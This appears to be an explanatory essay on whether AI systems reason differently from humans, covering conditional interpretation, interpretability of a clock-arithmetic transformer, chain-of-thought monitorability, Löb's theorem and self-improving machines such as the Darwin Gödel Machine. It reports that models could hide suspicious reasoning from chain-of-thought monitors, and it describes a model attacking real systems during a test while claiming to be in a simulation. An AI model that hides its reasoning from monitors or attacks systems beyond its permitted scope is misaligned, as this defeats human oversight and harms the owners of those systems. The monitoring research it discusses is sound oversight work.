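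Newer models also differ from people in how they interpret "if". *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 313 people in four languages. If Mary says "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50" and Paul doesn't mow it, people usually infer that he got nothing, although Mary didn't say so. If she says "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", people infer that the pizza is there whether or not he is hungry. Some models missed both inferences because they kept exactly to the textbook meaning of "if", which is also a human creation but which people follow less strictly. Others applied a single interpretation to both kinds of sentence.

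According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills argued in 2026 that GPT-5's judgements of probability form a coherent system that fits models borrowed from quantum theory. In ordinary probability, "A and B" is never more likely than A alone, but people sometimes judge that it is, and psychologists have used quantum mathematics to describe such judgements. So even if the claim about GPT-5 is right, its judgements would fit a kind of model that psychologists already apply to people. The claim is also in doubt, because the models' yes-or-no answers changed when the same paper changed the form of the question but kept the inferences about "probably" the same. Imannezhad and colleagues had used only one form of question, so they couldn't have detected this.

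### A network that adds with sines and cosines

Training can also produce methods that no person uses. One example comes from clock arithmetic, in which nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, using about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised these sums, but after much more training it could also do the rest. The researchers then worked out its method from the numbers inside the network.

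The method turns each number into an angle. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents an angle x by its sine and cosine and adds two angles with the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 and 5 these give the cosine and sine of 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock. To pick an answer, the network gives every possible answer a score. If z is the angle of a possible answer, the score is

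cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

The score is highest, at 1, when z points in the same direction as x + y. Two o'clock gets cos 360°, which is 1, while one o'clock and three o'clock each get about 0.87.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score about 0.998, too close to the right answer's score to distinguish them reliably. The network solves this by using about five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adding up the scores. A wrong answer that is next to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

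The network learned this method without being taught it, and nobody would teach a child to add this way. But the identities it uses are in school textbooks, and anyone can use them to prove that the right answer always gets the highest score. The proof covers an exact version of the method, which the network only approximates, but there are only 12,769 sums, so it is easy to check every one. Claude also uses an unfamiliar method, with two paths, to add 36 and 59, and it gets the ordinary answer.

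### What the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

No textbook described AlphaZero's chess concepts. Schut and colleagues gave four grandmasters positions to solve, showed them the moves AlphaZero would choose in those positions, and then tested them on new positions that involved the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the new positions than on the first set.

Four people is a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. But the players learned the concepts from examples, without having names for them, so people may be able to learn a concept that nobody can yet put into words.

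### Whether models use concepts that people cannot have

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, consider a more extreme possibility, that language models use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept at all. They let M stand for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately interpret. What remains is

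X = M \ H

that is, everything in M that is not in H. They call the members of X "xeno-representations". To count, a pattern inside the model must track something regular across many situations and make a difference to what the model does.

The researchers imagine, for instance, a pattern in a model that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected final chord, and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. People might call all of these "overturned expectations", but the model could be using a more exact distinction that leaves out some overturned expectations and includes other things. The paper's examples are all hypothetical, and the researchers do not claim to have found a real one.

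They support the possibility with an argument about sizes of infinity:

1. The internal state of a network is a list of numbers. If these can vary continuously, there are infinitely many possible states.
2. Any set of states counts as a property that a state can have. Cantor proved that an infinite collection has more subsets than members, and that there are too many subsets to put in a single numbered list.
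3. A description is a finite string of symbols. All such strings can go in a numbered list, shortest first.
4. So there are properties of the network's states that no description picks out.

The argument is correct, but it applies equally to a mercury thermometer. If temperature varies continuously, there are more sets of temperatures than descriptions, so most sets have no description. That is no reason to think thermometers respond to distinctions beyond human understanding. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of the properties they count are arbitrary, and that only experiments could show whether a model uses any distinction that people can't interpret.

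The argument may be even less relevant than they allow. Real networks store their numbers to a limited precision, so they have finitely many states. A device with three switches has 8 states and 2⁸ = 256 properties, and we could describe each property by listing the states that have it. Such a list would be impossibly long for a large network, but the network's code and weights fit in a file and determine how it responds in every state. Once we have the file, "the states in which this network would refuse the request" is a short description of a real distinction. So any distinction a real network makes has a finite description of this kind. We may still not understand what the distinction is for, and we can't find out by counting descriptions whether we ever could.

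### How to look for such concepts

Pierucci and colleagues propose a better approach than counting. Researchers should look for a pattern of internal activity that recurs in different contexts, then change it and check that the model's behaviour changes in a specific way, compared with random changes of the same size. Finally, they should try to describe what the pattern means. If the pattern is stable but no attempt describes it well, it is a candidate for reasoning that differs from human reasoning.

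Their proposal responds to a bias in earlier research. Most studies of what language models represent start with a human concept, such as truth or sentiment, and search for it inside the network. These studies mostly find human concepts because they look for them, so their results are not strong evidence that everything inside a model is familiar.

Researchers' failure to describe a pattern in a network is weak evidence that nobody could describe it. If Nanda and colleagues had never learned trigonometry, they could still have located the circles in their network, changed them and watched the sums go wrong, but they couldn't have properly described what the circles were doing until they had a school lesson in trigonometry. In a stricter test, borrowing from the chess experiment, researchers could show people many examples in which a pattern is active and see whether they learn to predict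 new ones. If talented people failed after months of practice, that would be much better evidence of a concept humans can't acquire.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that language models understand language and have beliefs and goals. They base this on what the models visibly do, such as answering questions, and deny that research on the networks' internal workings can reveal a model's mental states. In a chapter on "alien content" that they label speculative, they also ask whether a model could express something inaccessible to humans. This is hard to establish with their approach, because an observer has to interpret what a model does to credit it with a thought. Pierucci and colleagues avoid that problem by identifying an internal pattern first, but then they have to show that the pattern means anything.

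If a model had a concept we lack, some of its inferences would look invalid to us even if its logic were the same as ours. Someone who had never learned the word "cousin" would not see why Greg's mother's brother's son must be his cousin, and might wrongly suspect the speaker of using a different logic. So a reliable inference that we cannot follow is better evidence that we lack a concept than that the model has a different logic.

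### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, uses the word "alien" in a broader sense. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, which produces a system whose overall behaviour they can't fully explain, though they can understand small mechanisms inside it, as neuroscientists can with a brain. He argues that because this process is so unlike the one that produced human minds, we can't assume that such a system will share human principles or extend them to new situations as a person would.

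He worries mainly about values, and a system could misjudge how far the rule "stay within your instructions" reaches without making any mistake in logic. But his point about generalisation also applies to reasoning. Two people who learn modus ponens from a few examples will probably both apply it to electrons and to ghosts. We have less reason to expect this of a neural network, and the arguments about Fido suggest that networks sometimes apply a pattern where it doesn't hold.

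OpenAI has mainly checked how its models generalise by reading their chains of thought. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that this can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and answers alone. The company tries to base rewards only on the results of the reasoning, because a model punished for suspicious thoughts might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them.

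Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to keep the reasoning free from pressure.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can solve more problems without writing any reasoning at all.

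He thinks researchers may be able to overcome these problems, for example by training monitors that also have access to a network's internal activity.

### Chains of thought that stop looking like English

Written reasoning can also drift from ordinary language. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning without first being trained on worked examples. Its chains of thought were hard to read and switched between languages. When the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, the text became easier to read but the model performed slightly worse. The same year, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research found that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" in its chains of thought in ways that were hard to follow.

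Experiments with models that talk to one another suggest why a chain of thought might drift away from normal language. Pierucci and colleagues describe work by Lee, Cho and Kiela, who took agents that had learned a human language and trained them further with a reward for completing a task. The agents still communicated successfully, but their messages drifted away from normal usage. The reward depended on whether the other agent understood, and nothing rewarded them for being clear to people. A chain of thought is similar because usually only the model's own understanding of it affects the reward.

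Some reasoning may never become text. Fortune (2026), following a report in The Information, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, a method in which the network passes its internal activity through some of the same layers several times before it produces the next token. This lets it do more computation per token. According to Fortune, part of Astra's reasoning is therefore not in natural language, which makes it harder to monitor. Pachocki's three reasons, published a few days later, do not include this one.

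### Whether unreadable reasoning is evidence of a different logic

Unusual words, mixed languages and numbers that are never turned into words could all express ordinary inferences. Shorthand is unreadable to most people, but that doesn't mean stenographers have their own logic. The network that adds on a 113-hour clock produces no written steps, but it uses trigonometry taught in school.

Readable reasoning isn't strong evidence of ordinary logic either. Claude describes adding numbers by carrying the one when it has used a different method. Pierucci and colleagues recount a more serious case from 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems during a badly configured security test. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it had reached the real internet. Even when the evidence was clearer, it did not reliably stop. Anthropic eventually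 warned against inferring Claude's beliefs from its chain of thought.

When a chain of thought becomes unreadable, then, we mainly lose one source of evidence, and we can still use others. Quine's translator worked mainly from which sentences speakers accepted and rejected. Researchers can do the same with a model that writes nothing down, by giving it the same argument in many wordings and about many subjects. This would show whether an odd verdict is systematic enough to suggest a different logic. The odd verdicts described above have mostly changed with the wording or order of the questions, or faded when the model wrote out its steps.

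When a model writes a formal proof, the proof checker Lean checks only the finished version. If the model's hidden reasoning used a bad rule to choose which lemma to try first, and the lemma happened to work, the proof would not show the mistake.

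## Whether a machine can prove that its successor reasons soundly

Testing can expose flaws in a trained system's reasoning, but it can't guarantee that there are none. If a machine designed its own successor, either a new system or a modified version of itself, and knew the successor's rules of inference exactly, it could try to prove in advance that those rules never lead to a false conclusion.

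In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task. An "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses people at every such task, could therefore design better machines than people can, and those successors could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace current research on self-improving AI back to him. If each machine also chose how the next one reasons, the logic of the latest machine would depend on which ways of reasoning all the earlier ones had approved.

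### The Gödel machine

The most exact plan for such a machine comes from the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. His program may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with a problem solver, which can be a poor one, and a program that searches for proofs. The builder also supplies six groups of axioms, which describe:

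- how the hardware gets from one step to the next
- which events count as rewards and what each computation costs
- whatever the builder knows about the machine's surroundings
- standard mathematics, including arithmetic and probability theory
- the machine's own starting code
- its goal, such as the highest expected total reward over its lifetime.

The machine then works like this:

1. The proof searcher tries out many small programs that write proofs, and gives simpler programs more time.
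2. These programs can copy an axiom into the proof, apply a rule such as modus ponens to earlier lines, record a reading of the machine's own memory, or propose new code. They have no instruction for adding an unjustified line.
3. The searcher checks whether the last line of a proof has the form

   u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep searching)

   where u is the expected value of the machine's future, measured by its goal.
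4. If it does, the machine runs the new code, which may replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher and its axioms.

Suppose the machine earns a reward each time it presses a lever, but its starting program has to finish a very long set-up phase first. A short proof could show that the machine would do better to break off the set-up and start pressing.

The right-hand side of the inequality covers everything the searcher might find later, including better rewrites, so a proof of the inequality shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is "globally optimal", so the machine won't make a small improvement that prevents a larger one. Each rewrite is optimal only relative to what the machine's own searcher would have found in the time available.

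Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the machine also needs them to be true. If the builder wrongly believes that the lever will give rewards forever and writes this into the axioms, the axioms may still be consistent. The machine could then prove that it should delete everything except the code for pressing the lever.

The machine must use the builder's axioms to prove that its first rewrite is worthwhile. That rewrite may add new axioms, which the machine can use to justify the next one, but it adopted them only because the old axioms proved that doing so was worthwhile. Every later change therefore depends on the builder's axioms. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove from its axioms. This doesn't worry him, because he thinks humans couldn't do much without a proof either. That seems wrong, since engineers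 adopt most improvements because they work in tests. Later programs do the same, including the one that Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues describe in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*.

Even a modest rewrite may be harder to prove useful than it looks. Schmidhuber suggests that it could be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But a faster search is only useful if it leads to good rewrites, and the machine will carry out any rewrite it can prove good from its axioms. So the proof seems to need the premise that any rewrite the axioms prove good really is good. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that severely limits when a formal system can prove such a premise about itself.

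### Löb's theorem

Let S be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □P mean "S proves P". S can express facts about its own proofs, so □P → P, or "if S proves P, then P", is a statement in the language of S. Löb's theorem is that if S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

A consistent system S can prove □P → P only for those statements P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because □P → P only rules out that S proves P when P is false, so one might expect a sound system to prove it for every P.

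The derivation uses a sentence L, which we can construct by Gödel's method and which amounts to "if S proves this sentence, then P". Suppose that S proves □P → P. Then S can also prove each of these lines:

1. □P → P, by supposition
2. L ↔ (□L → P), by the construction of L
3. □L → □(□L → P), because a proof of L and line 2 together give a proof of the other side
4. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 3, because S can use modus ponens in its proofs
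5. □L → □□L, because S can check any proof written in S
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5
7. □L → P, from lines 6 and 1
8. L, from lines 7 and 2
9. □L, because the lines so far amount to a proof of L, and S can check it
10. P, from lines 7 and 9

Löb's theorem applies to any sentence P. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P is equivalent to "S does not prove 0 = 1", that is, S is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if S proves this, it also proves 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is therefore a special case of Löb's.

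### An agent that acts only on proofs

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, applied Löb's theorem to machines that modify themselves. Imagine an agent that may do something only after proving in S that it is safe. It wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It would be natural for the agent to reason as follows:

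1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in S that the action is safe.
2. If S proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So the successor will take only safe actions.

The agent can confirm the first line by examining the successor's code. The second line is □P → P, where P is "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, S can prove this line for a particular action only if S can prove that the action is safe. The agent would therefore have to prove separately that each action the successor might take is safe, even though it is building a cleverer successor to think of things it hasn't thought of itself.

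According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent "tiles" if it produces successors like itself. To trust a successor, the agent must be able to prove that whatever the successor concludes will be true, and the difficulty of doing this is called the Löbian obstacle. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) count the obstacle among the main open problems for any machine that makes something more intelligent than itself.

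The same difficulty arises when a machine builds an assistant rather than a successor. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in S. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine can establish that S proves A, but it can't conclude A from this. It has to get the whole proof and check every line, even though it has already established that the check will succeed.

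Sometimes the proof is too long to check. An example is the statement "Peano arithmetic cannot prove this statement in fewer than a googolplex symbols", whose shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is at least that long. Peano arithmetic has a short proof that the statement is provable, because either a shorter proof exists or checking every shorter string and finding no proof would itself prove the statement. A machine that worked in Peano arithmetic could therefore know that the statement has a proof in its own system, but never be able to assert the statement.

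### How Löb's theorem can lead to a bad choice

An agent that acts on proofs can also go wrong when it isn't building a successor. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It has access to its own code and searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x dollars, and if I take the ten I get y dollars". It takes the five if it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the ten.

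Given enough time, the program takes the five, even though the ten is worth more. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the program finds a proof of P, it will take the five. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true too, because in classical logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the program doesn't take the ten. So a proof of P would make P true. The program's formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and the program eventually finds that proof.

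Every step is valid, and the system has proved nothing false. But the program uses the classical "if" to work out what would happen if it acted differently, and the classical "if" isn't suitable for that. A builder could therefore prove that a machine's logic is sound and still find that the machine makes foolish decisions.

### Successors with weaker systems

Although a consistent system cannot prove its own soundness, it can prove that some weaker systems are sound. Let S₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let S₁ be S₀ plus the principle that whatever S₀ proves about any number is true of that number. S₂ adds the same principle about S₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in S₃ can approve a successor that reasons in S₂, because S₃ contains the very premise that the agent needs. The next few generations would look like this:

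| Generation | Reasons in | Strongest successor on this ladder that it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S₃ | one that uses S₂ |
| 2 | S₂ | one that uses S₁ |
| 3 | S₁ | one that uses S₀ |
| 4 | S₀ | none |

The fourth generation can still approve machines that use only a fragment of Peano arithmetic, but these would be weaker again.

Each step down loses theorems. Peano arithmetic can prove each case of Goodstein's theorem, and it can also prove that all these proofs exist. With the extra principle in S₁, the general theorem follows. The third generation can therefore prove the general theorem, but the fourth cannot, even if it is a much faster computer.

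The builder can postpone the problem by starting with a stronger system. The system S_ω, which combines S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, can prove the soundness of any one of them, so an agent that uses S_ω could approve a successor that uses S₁₀₀₀₀₀₀. But the agent has to pick a specific number, and this choice leaves only a million more generations. One can build still stronger systems by continuing through larger infinite ordinals, but the chain of successors still ends because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, which is also why Goodstein sequences reach 0.

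### Turing's attempt to climb the ladder

Someone who believes that Peano arithmetic is sound has good reason to accept S₁, and then S₂. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing asked how far one could get by continuing like this, repeatedly adding axioms that seem correct but that the earlier system cannot prove. He wanted to avoid the effects of Gödel's theorem as far as possible. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) defines an ordinal logic as a uniform method of assigning a formal system to each description of an ordinal. The ordinal represents how many times one has added new axioms.

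Turing found that this method can prove every true statement of the form "every number has this property", where a calculation can check each number. The method needs to go only one step beyond the first infinite ordinal, ω. Turing called a completeness theorem of this kind "of no value", even though it seems to offer a way round Gödel's theorem. A simplified version of his trick shows why. Fermat's last theorem, then unproved, is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

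1. Write a program that lists the axioms of a system U. It prints the axioms of Peano arithmetic one by one, and in between it searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem. If it ever finds one, it prints the extra axiom "U is consistent".
2. Let V be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "U is consistent".
3. Now reason in V. If there were a counterexample, U would have an axiom asserting its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem U would be inconsistent. But U is consistent. So there is no counterexample.

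V proves Fermat's last theorem in a few lines. V is also sound, because the theorem has no counterexample and the axioms of U are therefore just those of Peano arithmetic. But someone in 1939 who didn't know whether the theorem was true couldn't have known that V was sound, and so had no good reason to accept it. Turing's own version relies on the claim that a certain formula describes an ordinal, and he remarks that anyone who accepts this claim has already assumed Fermat's last theorem.

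In 1962, Solomon Feferman went much further, showing that repeatedly adding soundness principles can prove every true statement of arithmetic, including the twin prime conjecture if it is true. Each principle must cover all numbers at once, like the one used in S₁. Turing had added a separate principle for each sentence and conjectured that this would be enough, but Feferman showed that it isn't.

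In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) give new proofs of Feferman's result and work out exactly how many steps it needs. They regard the result as partly negative. Two descriptions of the same ordinal can lead to systems with different theorems, because a description can contain hidden information, as the description of U does. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of a theorem's depth, unless we allow only natural descriptions.

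This doesn't give a machine a mechanical way to find every truth. No single description can work for every true statement, even of the simple kind that Turing considered, because it would produce the kind of complete system that Gödel ruled out. Some infinite sequences of descriptions lead to every truth of arithmetic, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), nobody could define any of them, even in a language far more powerful than any programming language.

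Turing thought mathematics combines ingenuity, which finds useful steps, and intuition, which judges without conscious reasoning that something is correct. An ordinal logic would leave the ingenuity to mechanical rules and use intuition only to recognise that a formula describes an ordinal. No program can always tell whether a formula does so. A builder could tell a machine to add a soundness principle after every stage, but the instruction would cover only the stages that some finite program can generate. To go beyond them, the machine would need another instruction or a judgement of its own.

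### Changing what the machine may act on

If the machine can't prove soundness, the builder might relax the rule about when it may act. Weaver considers a machine that may act on A if it has proved either A or "S proves A". This solves the problem of the assistant, because the machine can act on the report without checking the proof. It also helps when a proof is too long to write down. The machine doesn't have to prove that S is sound, because the builder has decided to rely on S and written that into the rule.

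Weaver shows that the relaxed rule still has gaps. The machine might prove "either A is true, or S proves A" without being able to prove either half. It ought to be able to act, since either one would be enough, but the rule doesn't cover this case.

A machine that reasons in a formal system S might also prove that S can prove A(n) for every number n, but be unable to prove "for every n, A(n)". For example, let A(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can show that it proves A(n) for every n. If n is not the code of such a proof, S can confirm that by calculation. If n is the code of such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). But S can't prove the general statement if it is consistent, because it would then prove its own consistency.

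### Weaver's logic of assertible statements

Weaver's own solution adds a new word, "assertible", to the machine's language. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. A rule called capture lets the system infer "A is assertible" from A. The system has no general principle for inferring A from "A is assertible", because that would bring back Löb's problem.

With the word "assertible", the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. So if an assistant uses the same system and proves A, the machine can conclude that A is assertible. This also closes the two gaps. "A, or A is assertible" implies, by capture, that A is assertible. And if A(n) is assertible for every n, one of Weaver's axioms implies that "for every n, A(n)" is assertible. The builder then lets the machine act on any statement it has proved assertible.

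This escape requires a change of logic because of the sentence "this sentence is not assertible". If it were true, then by capture it would be assertible, which would make it false. So it is false. In classical logic, one could then show that a contradiction is assertible. Weaver therefore uses intuitionistic logic for statements about assertibility and keeps excluded middle for ordinary statements about numbers. The system can prove that if the sentence were assertible, a contradiction would be too, but it can't prove that the sentence is assertible.

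The machine still can't prove that assertible statements are true. Weaver proves from outside the system that it will never call a false statement of arithmetic assertible, as long as the axioms it started from are sound. The machine can't prove this itself, so its builder has to trust Weaver's proof and the original axioms. Each machine can pass the same system to its successor without weakening it, but only because it accepts "assertible" where the agent in the original problem required "true".

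### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns what a system proves outright, so a reasoner that is only ever nearly certain might avoid it. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues considered a reasoner that gives every statement A a probability P(A), including statements about its own probabilities. They wanted it to satisfy a reflection principle. For any two fractions a and b,

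if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1

or in words, if the probability of A is strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it is.

Paradoxical sentences don't make this impossible. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than one half". If P(G) were 0.2, the reasoner would be certain that P(G) is between 0.1 and 0.3. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) were 0.8, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except exactly one half. The reasoner is then certain that P(G) is between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around one half, but it is never certain whether P(G) is below, above or exactly one half.

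Christiano and colleagues proved that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle for every statement. Their proof doesn't show how to calculate those probabilities, and no program could even approximate them, for reasons similar to those that rule out a program that predicts whether other programs stop. The result shows that a reasoner can have nearly perfect knowledge of its own beliefs without contradiction, but it doesn't give a real machine a method for approving a successor.

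In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described the logical inductor, a method that a computer can carry out, at least in principle. It gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and revises those probabilities each day. We can think of the probabilities as prices for bets, which the inductor must set so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

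This condition leads to a kind of self-trust. On the assumption that more computation will lead it to give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, the inductor should already give that statement a probability of at least about 90 per cent. Similarly, if a good weather forecaster learned that tomorrow's better-informed forecast would give a 90 per cent chance of rain at the weekend, she would already expect rain.

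The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The inductor's trust in itself is approximate and applies to its own later beliefs, which come from running the same algorithm for longer. If the inductor designed a successor with a different algorithm, it would need some other reason to trust that successor.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated research note, examines when an agent that takes whichever action it expects to turn out best would see no advantage in modifying itself. It builds on a 2025 result that assumed perfect knowledge of what the agent would later judge best. The note shows that if this knowledge is off by a small amount, self-modification can look better by at most the same amount. The agent is sure to want to stay as it is only if these errors shrink towards zero as it learns, for all possible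 modifications at once. It is still not known whether a realistic agent's errors would do this.

### Giving up one of Löb's assumptions

One can also look for a step in Löb's derivation to reject. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, does this for logics of knowledge and belief, in which □P means "the agent knows P". The derivation needs four things:

- a self-referential sentence such as L
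- the principle that an agent who knows P and knows "if P then Q" also knows Q
- the principle that an agent who knows P knows that it knows P
- the rule that the agent knows everything the logic proves.

Most philosophers would add that whatever someone knows is true, which gives □P → P for every P. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every statement, including the false ones. Ahrenbach shows that the most popular logics of knowledge have this problem as soon as they allow self-referential sentences. He doesn't want to forbid those sentences, since people can think about them, and the second and fourth items belong to every standard logic of this type. That leaves the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Many people would give this up without much regret, because they have remembered answers they didn't think they knew.

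A machine that acts on formal proofs can't give up the third principle so easily. If □P means "S proves P", the principle is a fact about S, because any system with enough arithmetic can check its own proofs, whether or not its builder wants it to. The American logician Dan Willard constructed systems that prove their own consistency, but they contain less arithmetic and cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

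### What happens to the builder's logic

A machine can avoid most of these difficulties if it only has to prove that its successor follows the same rules. A small example is Mario Carneiro's attempt to prove, in Lean, that his own checker applies Lean's rules correctly. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a program can follow a set of rules correctly whether or not the rules are sound. A self-improving machine could use such proofs to replace its checker with faster ones for any number of generations without changing its logic.

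The machine might instead consider a successor with a different logic. Suppose the machine reasons in Peano arithmetic, and the successor would use the same axioms with intuitionistic logic. Even though the successor would accept fewer inferences, the machine can't prove it consistent. The double-negation translation works for arithmetic too, so if the intuitionistic system is consistent, the classical one is as well. Proving the intuitionistic system consistent would therefore give Peano arithmetic a proof of its own consistency.

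But the machine can easily prove that every theorem of the intuitionistic system is also a theorem of Peano arithmetic. Under Weaver's relaxed rule, which accepts "S proves A" in place of A, this lets it act on the successor's theorems. It could approve a successor with a much stranger logic in the same way, if it had a translation and a proof that its own system could prove every translated conclusion. The new logic might be faster or more convenient, but the machine could rely on it only for conclusions that its own system already supported.

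If each machine must prove that everything its successor proves is true, the logic gets weaker. The rules of inference may stay the same, but the axioms prove less with each generation. Even machines that made no mistakes and had unlimited computing power would lose the ability to prove Goodstein's theorem.

To extend the builder's logic, somebody has to accept a principle that the existing system can't prove. The builder can do this in advance, by telling the machine to add soundness principles or by giving it a system like Weaver's, but the additions are then the builder's own. Otherwise the machine needs a reason other than proof to accept new axioms. It could follow Gödel's suggestion and judge them by their consequences. Such a machine could go well beyond what its builder wrote, but it could also adopt a false axiom that had passed every check so far.

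## What present self-improving systems pass on to their successors

A machine that judged new axioms by their consequences would be testing its successors instead of proving them sound. Existing self-improving systems already test changes to their own code this way. They make a change, run the new version on a set of tasks and compare the scores, without first proving that the change will help.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

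In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a program that, unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, rewrites itself without first proving that each change will help. They think such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. For example, an extra tool for running tests sounds useful for a program that writes code, but it might confuse the language model that has to use it.

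The Darwin Gödel Machine produces coding agents. Each agent is a language model together with ordinary code that gives the model instructions and tools. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The machine then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at the test tasks and proposes an improvement to itself.
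3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts the test tasks and gets a score.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the machine discards it.

The main test was SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a subset of these problems, up from 20 per cent at the start. It could now view chosen lines of a file instead of the whole file, try a task several times and have a language model pick the best attempt. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a machine that kept only improvements would not have produced this agent.

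In a comparison run, the original agent did all the rewriting, and progress soon slowed. The improved agents therefore seem to have been better at making improvements too.

The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout the SWE-bench run, so the same network produced the reasoning behind every rewrite. The agents could not retrain it, nor could they change the benchmark or the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive. If the model tended to accept some invalid argument, no rewrite could remove that tendency, though a rewrite might catch the resulting mistakes by having the model check its work.

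Code and model can also pass to a successor separately. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 per cent of the problems and the best evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) lists later systems of this kind with reported scores of 56.7 and 78.3 per cent on 60 problems from the same benchmark. These systems used different language models, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from better self-modification.

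### Limiting the risk of mistaken upgrades

A score on a few dozen tasks depends partly on luck, so a machine that tries enough useless changes will eventually find one that seems to help. To limit this risk, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a machine that adopts a change only if a separate test on fresh data gives strong statistical evidence that it helps.

Suppose the builder accepts a 5 per cent risk that the machine will ever adopt a change that isn't an improvement. The builder can divide this risk among the tests by giving test number k a chance of at most

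0.05 / (k(k + 1))

of passing such a change. That is 2.5 per cent for the first test, about 0.8 per cent for the second and about 0.4 per cent for the third. The total never exceeds 5 per cent, however many tests the machine runs.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a program that adjusted its own method for calculating areas under curves. In one version of the experiment, 76.5 per cent of the runs that used only a quick check on eight tasks adopted at least one change that was no improvement. Stricter tests prevent many of these mistakes, but they need more evidence and can reject useful changes. They also don't guarantee that the program will find any improvements.

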